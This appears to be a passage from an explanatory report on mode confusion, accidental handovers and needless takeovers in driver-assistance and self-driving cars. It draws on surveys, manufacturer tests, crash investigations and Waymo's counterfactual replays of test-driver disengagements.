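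The evidence supports part of this. The participants had received written information by email and a detailed explanation in the car, which is more than many owners get, and half of them still confused the modes, so a lack of information can't be the whole problem. The attempts to use Level 3 in the wrong place can also be linked fairly directly to things drivers had read or to their own cars. The link is weaker for mode confusion, because saying that drivers mixed up Level 2 and Level 3 because they did not understand what each was for comes close to restating the error. The failure of two displays also does not show that a third would fail. Kim and colleagues suspect that drivers let go of the wheel more often with the new display because it showed the hands-on reminder as a small icon, whereas the old one had a large picture in the centre.

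A larger survey, *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024), found that drivers' expectations of automated cars vary. It asked 838 licensed drivers, most of them in the US and Britain, about hypothetical situations. Respondents imagined pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator while a car was driving in partial or conditional automation. For conditional automation, they also imagined a request to take over. They said who would mainly be steering and controlling speed afterwards, and whether they would keep their hands on the wheel.

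| After this event | Hands on wheel, partial | Hands on wheel, conditional | Driver steers, partial | Driver steers, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the brake | over 99% | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Turning the wheel | over 99% | 77% | 94% | 85% |
| Pressing the accelerator | over 99% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Takeover request | not asked | 95% | not asked | over 90% |

The striking agreement about hands in partial automation seems at odds with the five drivers in Gothenburg who let go of the wheel. People may know the rule when they answer a questionnaire but not apply it on the road. The question was also about the moments just after an intervention, when a driver has a particular reason to hold the wheel.

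In conditional automation, about half of the respondents thought they would be steering after pressing the brake, and half thought the car would. The car was imaginary, so neither answer was wrong, but whichever rule a manufacturer chooses will surprise a large share of its customers. The one clear mismatch with real cars was in partial automation, where nearly half of the respondents expected to control the speed themselves after turning the wheel. Kim and colleagues checked the owner's manuals of nine brands, and in all nine the cruise control stays on. A driver who steers around an obstacle and believes they now control the speed may be surprised in the same way Degani was on the exit ramp.

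Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so people seem to have guessed with some confidence. Only 229 of the 838 respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, so the survey describes newcomers' beliefs better than those of experienced owners.

When asked how they would respond to a takeover request, 73% of respondents said they would put their hands on the wheel and 34% said they would press a button (they could choose several answers). This helps to explain why two drivers in Gothenburg responded to a takeover request by adjusting their grip, even though only the buttons in that car ended Level 3. They thought the car was warning them about the position of their hands.

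In most surveys, researchers can't check whether an owner's belief is right because they don't know how the car is equipped. Mohammad and colleagues used an equipment catalogue to check. Most of their respondents were confident about what their cars had, including many who were wrong. Those who were both right and confident tended to mention having used the system, received clear feedback from the car or had the dealer explain it. The survey can't show whether use or knowledge came first, because owners who know about a system are also more likely to try it.

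### What Ford found before it launched BlueCruise

Manufacturers seldom publish their own tests. Ford's became known because the company submitted them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, which was investigating BlueCruise. The public versions are redacted, but reporters saw the unredacted documents and described them in February 2026 in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*.

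In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system, on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. If the automatic steering fails and the car leaves its lane, the driver is supposed to steer it back. One in four drivers wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back. Eighty percent missed the first signal to take control, a flashing green light, although they noticed later warnings.

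In 2019, Ford tested a system it was developing on Highway 101 in California. More than half of the drivers failed to press the correct adaptive cruise control button, and 60% were wrong about who would steer the car back into its lane. When Ford simulated an event that required the driver to take the wheel, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

These figures measure different things, so combining them into a single figure for "confused drivers" would mean very little. The false belief about steering is mode confusion in the broad sense. Missing a green light is a failure to notice, and the 80% may have understood what the light meant. Pressing the wrong button is mode confusion only if the driver then believes that the system is on.

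Both companies dispute that the results describe their customers today. GM told The Wall Street Journal that the 2018 study reflects neither its current system nor customers' present familiarity with hands-free driving, and that drivers have covered 800 million miles with the technology. Ford said it had improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of its alerts before the launch, and that nearly 100% of the people in its pre-launch tests understood the system's "critical components" after a single drive. Ford also said that neither customer feedback nor its own research since the launch has shown any sign that drivers find the technology confusing.

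The point about learning is fair, since the three drivers in Gothenburg who lost track of the mode after Level 3 did so at their first takeover request and not at later ones. But a driver who can explain the modes right after a test drive may still lose track of which one is active six months later. Some of the airline pilots whom Sarter and Woods studied had this problem. Ford's figure also depends on what Ford counted as critical.

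### Getting from behaviour to belief

Researchers cannot directly observe what mode a driver believes the car is in, so they infer it from what the driver does or says. Plum and Shi know of no established standard for doing this. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* distinguishes mode confusion from mode error, which is an action that would suit a different mode. Cameras record mode errors, but much of the literature reports them as mode confusion.

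Gaze is a common measure, but it would not distinguish Anna from Ben, because both would look away from the road. Plum and Shi list trust, risk tolerance, workload, tiredness and traffic among the things that can cause the same behaviour. Their tree diagram branches from a correct or incorrect belief to suitable or unsuitable behaviour, and they suggest that each path has its own probability.

Treating every driver who lets go of the wheel as confused about the mode can greatly overstate mode confusion, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5% of drivers in Level 2 believe they are in Level 3, and 90% of them take their hands off the wheel. Suppose 10% of the drivers who know the mode also let go. Out of 1,000 drivers, 45 who are confused and 95 who know the mode would let go. A researcher who counted all 140 as confused would be wrong about two-thirds of them, even though confused drivers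 are nine times as likely to let go.

Asking drivers which mode the car is in can prompt them to check the display and correctly answer a question they would have got wrong a second earlier. Van der Ploeg and colleagues warn that "freeze probes", which stop the task to question the participant, may interrupt its flow and affect behaviour. Eom and Lee could pause their simulator and cover the display before asking, but researchers can't pause traffic on a motorway. Asking drivers to think aloud, as the Gothenburg researchers did, is less disruptive, but it may also make them reflect on things they would otherwise ignore. Asking after the drive avoids the interruption but misses any confusion the driver never discovered.

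Drivers' accounts can also conflict with the car's records. In May 2025 a Ford pickup hit a guardrail near Toledo, Ohio, and rolled over. A Ford engineer riding as a passenger told the company that her husband, who was driving, had tried to turn BlueCruise off and couldn't. In a court filing, he blamed a cruise control malfunction. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that neither system had been active in the 20 seconds before the crash, and its data showed the accelerator fully pressed. Even if the data are right about what the truck was doing, they can't establish what the driver believed it was doing.

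Other measures have similar weaknesses. Drivers may react slowly to a takeover request because of fatigue rather than mode confusion. Heart rate and skin conductance can indicate stress or mental effort, but not the cause, and the sensors may get in the driver's way. Even when a driver looks confused, the confusion may not be about the mode. In Banks and colleagues' study, one driver kept both hands off the wheel for 77 seconds, through a visual warning and then an alarm, until the safety driver intervened. The researchers took the driver's confused reaction to the alarm as a sign of mode confusion. But Autopilot was on, and the driver may only have been puzzled by the noise.

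The usual advice is to combine methods. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a scheme by Kurpiers and others that pairs a five-part questionnaire about the driver's knowledge with records of gaze and driving. If a driver misdescribes Level 2 in the questionnaire and also stops watching the road while using it, a false belief becomes the more likely explanation. This approach takes time and is hard to use with large numbers of people. In April, Plum and Shi (2026) were still working on a survey of the competing definitions and measures, *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving*.

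Regulators also need a consistent way to measure mode confusion before they can set a limit on it. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, observed in a study for the Dutch transport ministry that when authorities decide whether to clear a vehicle model for the road (type approval), they do not yet seriously consider how well the driver and system interact.

### Why there is no rate per mile

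None of these figures measures how often mode confusion occurs per mile driven. The surveys and Ford's percentages count people rather than events. The road studies count events, but in conditions that produce more of them than an ordinary trip would. The Warwickshire study found five confusions in eight hours, or one every 96 minutes, but its film came from an experiment on handing over control, in which researchers prompted the drivers to switch Autopilot on and off. The Gothenburg route similarly included eight planned takeover requests in about 45 minutes. Drivers can lose track of the mode each time it changes, so a commuter who switches the system on once and leaves it on has far fewer chances to become confused. However, drivers with a researcher beside them probably pay more attention than drivers alone, which would make confusion less frequent in the studies.

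Mileage is easy to find, but there is no count of confusions to divide by it. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reported in December 2026 that drivers had passed 1 billion miles in five years. By February, Ford had reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which its driving automation may have been on. Crash reports can't supply the missing count, because most confusions presumably end without a crash, and many crashes, like the one in San Antonio, have other explanations. NHTSA has also received more than 2,000 complaints about BlueCruise and Ford's related features, but these depend on a driver noticing a problem and choosing to report it.

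One way to get a rate would be to question ordinary drivers at random moments. This gives the share of miles that people drive while confused, which is related to the rate by a simple formula:

share of miles driven while confused = confusions per mile × average length of a confusion in miles

If drivers become confused about the mode once every 1,000 miles and stay confused for two miles, they are confused for 0.2% of the miles they drive. Researchers who questioned drivers at random points would find a confused driver once in every 500 questions on average, so finding 100 would take about 50,000 questions. They would rarely catch brief confusions, including the dangerous kind in which the car has just stopped steering and the driver hasn't noticed.

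Car records would be more efficient. Researchers would need a representative group of consenting owners and a log of the driver's hands, gaze and pedal inputs, along with every mode change and whether the driver or the car had caused it. A program could then pick out mismatches, such as hands leaving the wheel just after the automatic steering has switched off. The car or a researcher would ask drivers what they had thought was happening soon after a sample of these events, and after a sample of ordinary moments for comparison. Researchers could use the answers to estimate what proportion of the mismatches were real confusions and how many confusions the program had missed. They could then divide the corrected total by the miles driven in each mode to get a rate per mile, and by the number of mode changes to compare designs more fairly.

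Such a study would need only about 100,000 miles of driving if drivers mistook the mode once per 1,000 miles. That distance would yield about 100 confirmed confusions, enough to estimate the rate with a statistical error of about 10%, before any error in the method of confirming them. BlueCruise users have driven that far hands-free every four or five hours, on average, since the launch.

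## Accidental handovers through the pedals and the steering wheel

Some drivers in the road studies lost track of the mode because they had accidentally changed it, with a light touch on the wheel in Warwickshire or with a pedal in Gothenburg. They didn't know they had triggered a change, so they thought the car was still in the previous mode.

### Why the car has to obey

A pedal sensor measures how far the pedal has moved, and a steering sensor measures turning force, but neither measures the driver's intention. A driver may press the accelerator to get out of a lorry's way, but the same reading can come from a foot meant for the brake, a leg gone slack in sleep, or a driver who finds the car a little slow and wants to speed it up without taking over.

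The car can't wait to find out whether the driver meant to take control. A driver swerving around a child has no time to confirm the command on a screen, so designers make the car respond at once and accept that it will also respond to accidental inputs. Requiring more force on the pedals or steering wheel would prevent some accidental handovers, but a weak or startled driver might then fail to take control in an emergency.

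The steering wheel is more awkward than the pedals because many Level 2 cars also use it to check on the driver. BlueCruise does this in hands-required mode, and so did the 2019 Tesla Model S. The driver has to push hard enough to show that somebody is there, but not so hard that the automatic steering switches off. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in the lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash at Key Largo, NHTSA noted 20 further crashes after Tesla recalled cars with Autopilot. Of these, 14 involved either a frontal collision or an inadvertent disengagement. That figure combines the two kinds of crash, so it isn't a count of accidental handovers.

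### What each control cancels

Braking normally cancels cruise control until the driver switches it back on. In some brands, it also turns off the automatic steering. Turning the wheel interrupts the automatic steering, but the cruise control stays on in all nine brands whose manuals Kim and colleagues checked.

The accelerator is the least predictable of the three, as two of the cars below show.

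| Car | Driver's input | What stopped | What stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car with cruise control | Braking | Speed control | Automatic steering, in some makes |
| Level 2 cars of nine brands | Turning the wheel | Automatic steering | Cruise control |
| Tesla Model S on Autopilot, 2019 | Pressing the accelerator part of the way | Speed control, including its braking | Automatic steering |
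| Waymo test minivan, 2018 | Touching the accelerator | All self-driving | Warnings |

In the Model S, Autopilot stayed engaged with the accelerator pressed up to 20%. The driver then set the speed while the car steered, and the cruise control no longer braked for anything. After six seconds, a dashboard message warned the driver of this. When the driver released the pedal, the cruise control resumed at its set speed, the behaviour that surprised Degani on the exit ramp.

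Automatic emergency braking and the forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle ahead, are separate from the cruise control. According to Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, the evidence at the Key Largo trial showed that both stay on when the driver presses the accelerator. The article is less definite about Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also makes turns on city streets.

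It is reasonable to design a car so that pressing the accelerator either ends all automation or leaves the steering on. Ending all automation is easy to explain to a driver, but if the press was an accident, nobody is driving. Leaving the steering on avoids that, but a driver who feels the car following the road may assume that it is still detecting obstacles. Both weaknesses have contributed to crashes.

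### Two sleeping safety drivers

In June 2018, a Waymo safety driver was alone in a self-driving Chrysler Pacifica on a freeway in Mountain View, California. After about an hour on the road, he appeared to doze off, and his foot touched the accelerator, which switched off the self-driving software. A bell signalled that the car was in manual mode and a second alert sounded, but he woke only when the minivan ran into the median. He then turned around and drove back to the office. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* took this account from The Information, which cited two people familiar with the matter. Waymo has not published the log. It later put two safety drivers in each car on night shifts.

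The second case involved May Mobility, which runs small autonomous shuttle services, in Atlanta in January 2026. The safety driver fell asleep with his right hand resting on the steering wheel. His hand kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. He went to hospital. These details come from the company's report to NHTSA, as described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The article counts the crash among those that happened in autonomous mode. If that is right, his hand blocked the steering without triggering a handover.

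It is hard to see what override rule would have saved the Atlanta car. If the car had treated the hand as a takeover, it would have given the steering to a sleeping man. A steering motor strong enough to overpower his hand could also overpower a driver trying to swerve around a pedestrian.

Both cases show that a supervisor can cause a crash merely by being within reach of the controls. As far as the published accounts reveal, both cars were coping until the supervisor accidentally operated the controls. The same men asleep on the back seat would have done no harm, and the same reasoning supports locking the controls against passengers in driverless cars. Neither case establishes mode confusion. The Waymo driver was asleep, so he wasn't misreading anything and a clearer display would not have helped him, although his last waking belief, that the car was driving, arguably became false when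 his foot moved.

### Key Largo, where the car kept steering

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo. Autopilot was on and limited him to 45 mph because he was not on a highway. He pressed the accelerator and drove at 62, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

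According to the car's log, as described in the District Court's order, McGee never pressed the accelerator beyond 20%, so the car kept steering. The message that cruise control would not brake appeared 66 seconds before the crash, more than a mile away at 62 mph. The next warning came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert and recorded no cause. By then the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated, although both could work at up to 90 mph. Before the trial, the two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator.

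McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that watching for them was his job. But he thought that on Autopilot it would stop for a parked car. At the trial he said he had become "too comfortable" with the technology and had expected it to help if he made a mistake. "I do feel like it failed me," he added, according to courtroom notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

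This is better evidence of mode confusion than either sleeping driver, though only in the broad sense. McGee knew Autopilot was on but misjudged what it would do, since the cruise control could not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The car might not have braked even with his foot off the pedal. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) described the car's emergency braking as covering only obstacles in its lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road.

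The order doesn't establish whether McGee knew that his own foot had suspended the braking, which is the most important question for the override logic. If he knew, he took a risk, but if he didn't, the design misled him, and one silent message a minute before the crash was a poor way to correct his mistake.

There is also reason to doubt that McGee's belief explains the crash, because he habitually relied too much on Autopilot despite repeated warnings. In three months of ownership, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot switches off for the rest of a drive because the driver has ignored repeated warnings. He often got round this by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, and on average he was using Autopilot again within two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

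McGee's testimony also came years later, when he had good reason to shift some of the blame. The order quotes him telling the emergency operator and the police that he had dropped his phone, looked down and been using cruise control. In those quoted remarks, he did not say he had expected the car to stop. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, attributed the crash to both complacency and confusion about Autopilot. She acknowledged that she had no study or data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users, and that McGee's phone might have distracted him even in a car without Autopilot.

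In August 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. It put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on the company, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*. Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash and that no existing car would have stopped when its driver was telling it to go. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, is now before the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. In September, Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reported the plaintiffs' response that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla's driver was misled about Autopilot's safety. In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

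The verdict is weak evidence about McGee's state of mind, whatever the court decides. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads like Card Sound Road and monitored drivers more closely, and a jury could accept either argument without deciding what McGee thought he was doing with the pedal.

### Full throttle in Katy and Toledo

McGee's foot was light and steady. In two more recent crashes, the records show the accelerator pressed all the way down.

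On the evening of 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver was making food deliveries and told first responders that the car was on "autopilot". The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that he had engaged FSD, but says he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. It also says that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, against a speed limit of 30 mph.

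According to a court affidavit described by KPRC (2026), a Houston television station, the car had slowed almost to a stop when the driver pressed the accelerator, overriding FSD's control of the speed. Soon afterwards FSD signalled a left turn and the wheel began to turn left. The driver pressed the accelerator again, and the wheel turned back to the right. Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* reports that it took under six seconds to reach full throttle. The car got up to 73 mph. Investigators found no sign of braking in the final minute before the crash, and no stuck pedal, floor mat or mechanical fault to explain the acceleration.

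The word "overrode" doesn't make clear how much control the driver took from the software. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* interpreted it to mean that accelerating had disabled FSD. The Marquette article calls the word somewhat misleading because, at least in Autopilot, pressing the accelerator leaves the steering on. The headline of Condon (2026), *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, says a human was steering the car, but the NTSB's finding concerns only the accelerator. The published accounts don't establish whether the driver or the software turned the wheel back to the right. This matters because a driver who pulled the car out of its turn would have been awake and acting deliberately.

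The driver's account doesn't help much. He remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and said he then "passed out". Medical tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. If he did lose consciousness, the Katy crash resembles the Waymo crash, except that he pressed the accelerator harder.

Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July. They cite searches on his phone from the weeks before, including "tesla fsd too timid", as evidence that he deliberately overrode the car's speed. TechSpot reports that, according to the affidavit, he also pressed the accelerator several times in that neighbourhood. Impatience would explain those earlier presses, and such deliberate but needless takeovers are fairly common. It does much less to explain why he would hold the pedal down while heading for a house.

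Mode confusion is possible here but not established. He may have thought that FSD would complete the turn, or slow down for the end of the road, however hard he pressed the pedal, but none of his reported statements show this. His statement that the car was driving itself might be an honest memory of the minutes before the override, or an attempt to avoid blame. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, as Covering Katy News noted when the preliminary report appeared.

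The Toledo crash of May 2025 is even harder to interpret because the driver's account and Ford's data conflict about which pedal he pressed. He said he was taking a motorway exit in his Ford F-150 and tapped the brakes to slow down, but the truck accelerated. The data showed the accelerator fully down. His wife said he had been trying to switch off BlueCruise because the truck was drifting out of its lane. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that the automation was already off and that any confusion concerned "the driver's pedal application".

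If Ford's data are right and the driver's wife described his belief accurately, he thought BlueCruise was on when it was off, which is mode confusion even in the narrow sense. But he may have formed that belief only after pressing the wrong pedal. A driver who is sure his foot is on the brake while his truck speeds up will naturally conclude that the truck is driving itself. In that case, the pedal error caused the false belief about the mode, and the belief had no effect of its own.

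### Wrong pedal or wrong belief

Drivers sometimes hit the accelerator instead of the brake even in cars with no automation. When the car surges, the driver may press harder on what feels like the brake, which makes the car surge more. The record then shows full throttle and no braking, as in both Katy and Toledo. Electrek thinks the Katy driver made a panicked error of this kind. Pedal error doesn't fit Key Largo, where McGee held a moderate speed for over a minute.

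Automation could still make pedal errors more likely. A driver whose feet have been idle for ten minutes has to find the brake again without looking. Another possible reason, suggested by Electrek, is that FSD users often keep a foot ready on the accelerator to hurry the car through empty intersections, so the foot is already there when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but it is one journalist's reading of one crash. If it is right, automation helped cause the crash without any mode confusion, since a driver can know that FSD is on and still hit the wrong pedal.

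Four explanations are in play for a crash in which the driver's foot overrode the automation, and each should leave somewhat different traces:

| Explanation | Expected pedal record | Other evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pedal | A deep press, held or increased, at a point where the driver had reason to brake | Video of the driver's feet |
| False belief about the mode | Pedal use that would be sensible if the belief were true | A recent mode change, or an account that the driver gave before seeing the data |
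| Deliberate push for speed | Pressure that eases off at the speed the driver wants | Similar presses earlier in the trip |
| Sleep or fainting | Pressure that takes no account of the road | No steering force from the driver, or video of the driver's face |

The Katy record fits the first row well, but it could also fit the last. A second-by-second pedal trace would help distinguish them. A sudden stamp on the pedal would suggest a driver trying to brake, while a slow press would be more consistent with a leg going slack or a driver wanting more speed. News accounts of the court documents differ on whether the pedal took up to six seconds to reach the floor or stayed there for about six seconds. Investigators would also need the driver's force on the steering wheel, recorded separately from the motor's, and a list of the functions that were still on.

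After an earlier Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, in 2021, the NTSB determined that Autopilot could not have been in use because the street had no lane lines. Cruise control would have worked only up to 30 mph, and the car had reached 67. Fortune (2023) also reported that the accelerator had moved in a way "consistent with driver activity" in the last five seconds. This evidence ruled out automation as the source of the speed, but it could not show what the driver thought was happening.

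To tell whether a driver misunderstood the mode or pressed the wrong pedal, investigators depend on interviews. Before mentioning the data, they should ask what the driver expected the car to do and what each pedal does in that mode. A driver who says that FSD brakes for a dead end even with the accelerator down has a false belief that could explain the crash. A driver who describes the override correctly but insists they pressed the brake probably hit the wrong pedal.

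Manufacturers could use their own logs to find out whether automation makes pedal errors more common, which single crashes can't show. They could count the times a driver pressed the accelerator hard and then switched abruptly to the brake, which would include the many errors that end without a crash. They would then compare the rate in the minute after automation ends with the rate in ordinary manual driving, using the same drivers on similar stretches of road. If the rates are the same, these are ordinary pedal errors that happened to occur in automated cars. A higher rate after automation would mean that the handover itself contributes, and manufacturers could then check whether the rate is highest among drivers who misunderstand what the pedals do.

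## Why human supervisors take over when they need not

Most takeovers are deliberate. Many turn out to be needless, but a supervisor who makes them may still be doing the job well, because not taking over when the automation fails usually does far more harm than taking over when there was no need.

### When a takeover is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that the automation is about to fail and cause harm unless the supervisor acts. Let C_m be the harm of a missed intervention and C_f the harm of a needless one. Staying out then does *p* × C_m of harm on average. Taking over does (1 − *p*) × C_f, assuming that a takeover always works when the situation calls for one. Taking over is the better choice when it does less harm, which happens when

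*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

Suppose a missed intervention does 99 times as much harm as a needless one. A supervisor should then take over whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1%. If the chance is 2%, 49 out of 50 takeovers will be needless, but taking over is still right, because those 49 together do about half as much harm as the one failure that the fiftieth prevents.

The harm of a needless takeover depends on the traffic. Slowing down on an empty road delays the car by a few seconds, but braking hard in front of a lorry could cause a crash. If a missed intervention would be only four times as harmful as a needless one, the threshold for taking over rises to 20%. The supervisor therefore has to judge the automation and the surroundings at once, and an error about either can lead to the wrong decision.

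Takeovers can also fail to prevent the harm. If a takeover works only with probability *q*, the threshold becomes C_f / (C_f + *q* × C_m). A supervisor who waits learns more about whether the automation is failing, but *q* falls in the meantime, and by the time the failure is obvious it may be too late to prevent the harm. This is another reason a careful supervisor acts on weak evidence.

### Better automation makes a larger share of takeovers needless

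As an illustration, suppose that 100 in a million moments of driving need an intervention. The supervisor catches 90% of these and intervenes needlessly in 0.1% of the rest. Now suppose that the automation becomes ten times better while the supervisor stays the same.

| | Original automation | Ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| Moments that need an intervention | 100 | 10 |
| Needed takeovers | 90 | 9 |
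| Missed interventions | 10 | 1 |
| Needless takeovers | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of takeovers that were needed | about 8% | about 1% |

This supervisor leaves the car alone in 99.9% of the moments when it needs no help. But there are so many of those moments that the other 0.1% still produces far more needless takeovers than needed ones. When the automation improves, the needed takeovers nearly disappear while the needless ones remain. To keep the needed share of takeovers at 8%, the supervisor would have to become ten times less likely to intervene needlessly.

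A perfectly informed supervisor would in fact change. If all the moments that prompt a takeover look alike, the chance of failure in each is 8% with the original automation, well above a threshold of 1%. With the better automation it is 0.9%, just below the threshold, so the same worrying sight no longer quite justifies taking over. (Past some point the needless takeovers do more harm than the needed ones prevent, which bears on whether to keep a supervisor at all.)

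Real supervisors have little chance to make this adjustment because they rarely find out whether a takeover was needed. Failures may also be so rare that months pass without one, and a supervisor who learned to be cautious with last year's software has no obvious point at which to become less so.

### The motorcyclist in Mountain View

In October 2018, a needless takeover of a Waymo car caused a crash that injured a motorcyclist. Waymo described the crash to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in a *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle*. Four months earlier, in the same city, a Waymo driver had fallen asleep and switched off the software with their foot.

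On the morning of 19 October, in daylight and on a dry road, a Waymo minivan was driving itself west along El Camino Real at about 21 mph, in the second lane from the left. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car on the left began to move into the minivan's lane to get round the truck. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change lanes to the right. A motorcycle that had been following the minivan at about 28 mph had just entered the right-hand lane to overtake, and it hit the minivan's right rear corner. The motorcyclist reported injuries and went to hospital, and the minivan's bumper was slightly damaged.

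In Waymo's blog post *The very human challenge of safe driving*, the company's chief executive wrote that the driver had not seen the motorcyclist move out from behind. The software had been tracking the car and the motorcycle and, according to the post, had correctly predicted what each would do. When Waymo simulated the event without the takeover, the minivan slowed, moved slightly to one side within its lane, and hit nobody.

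The driver's decision to intervene was probably reasonable, since he saw a car coming into his lane and could not know that the software had planned a response. But he misjudged the harm his own manoeuvre could do, because he was watching the car on his left and the danger was behind him on the right.

He also made two decisions, whether to take over and what to do next. Had he taken over and braked gently in his lane, he would have done roughly what the software did in the simulation, and the motorcycle would probably have passed him, making the takeover needless but harmless. A supervisor who has been watching rather than driving may be especially likely to make the second decision badly, because choosing a safe escape requires knowing what is currently in the lanes on both sides.

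Waymo argues convincingly that sensors facing every way have an advantage over a driver looking one way. Its claim that the software would have avoided the crash is harder to assess, because the post gives no distances or speeds for the simulation, and Waymo used the crash to argue for self-driving cars. The form records the minivan in "conventional mode" because the driver had taken over before the impact. A count of only those crashes that occurred in autonomous mode would therefore omit this one, although it happened because a person was supervising the automation.

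### Replaying the event without the takeover

Waymo explained its method of counterfactual simulation two years later. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe roughly these steps:

1. Engineers give the simulator the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, together with its sensor recordings.
2. They run the driving software from that moment and calculate how the car would have moved over the next few seconds.
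3. They compare this path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If the car never overlaps with another road user, they count no contact.
4. If there is an overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movements with those of a model of how people avoid collisions. The model has a reaction time and limits on how hard a person can brake or swerve.
5. If the two still collide, they count a simulated contact and estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and the type of object.

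The fourth step is necessary because other road users were reacting to the supervisor's driving. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts slowing for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the vehicle behind runs into it, because the driver behind had no reason to brake in the recording, though a real driver would probably have slowed down if the car ahead had.

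Waymo applied the method to 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with test drivers around Phoenix in 2019. More than 99.9% of disengagements, meaning any exit from automated mode, led to no simulated contact. Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of disengagements had anything to do with safety, so the total must include many routine ones. The 99.9% figure therefore can't be read as the share of disengagements that were mistakes.

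By Waymo's reckoning, the test drivers prevented 27 of the 47 contacts that would otherwise have occurred, even though nearly all their disengagements prevented nothing. The other 20 actually happened, some as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The count covers all driving, including 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo identified the 27 by simulation, which also showed that two of the actual contacts would have been somewhat worse without a takeover. In four of the simulated contacts, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The software would have turned into the other vehicle's path each time if the test driver had not taken over.

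The share of needed takeovers depends heavily on which takeovers a company counts. Earlier figures from Google, where Waymo began, covered only disengagements related to safety. Google judged that 13 of 69 such events in 2014 and 2015 (19%) would have led to a contact if the driver had not taken over, according to 4brad's *Google releases detailed intervention rates*. Two of the 13 contacts would have been with traffic cones. Eight of the 13 came in about 53,000 miles in late 2014 and five in about 370,000 miles in 2015, so the rate per mile fell by about 90%.

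These results come from older software. Schwall and colleagues replayed each event with the version that was in the car at the time, because Waymo had used the same events to improve later versions. Waymo also chose drivers with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness, so an ordinary owner would probably prevent fewer contacts.

### How far to trust the replay

Engineers running a simulation have to assume how other people would have behaved. Late one night, a driver came towards a Waymo car on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. A more alert driver might have avoided the collision. The model also produced only one response to each situation, whereas real reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues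 acknowledge that some simulated contacts might not have happened, and that some apparently safe events might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted.

Errors of that second kind may be harder to find, because the engineers use the model of human behaviour only if the paths overlap. Suppose a cyclist stops because the test driver has braked sharply. In the replay the car carries on, the recorded cyclist still stops, and the paths never cross. The engineers would count the takeover as needless, although without it the cyclist might have ridden into the car's path. The sensor recordings have a similar limitation. After the takeover they show the road from where the supervisor drove, and the software might have taken the car somewhere with a different view.

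The method also counts only contacts, so a takeover that turned a very near miss into a comfortable gap does not count as preventing anything. The results have no category for crashes that a takeover caused, like the one in Mountain View, so they show the good the test drivers did better than the harm.

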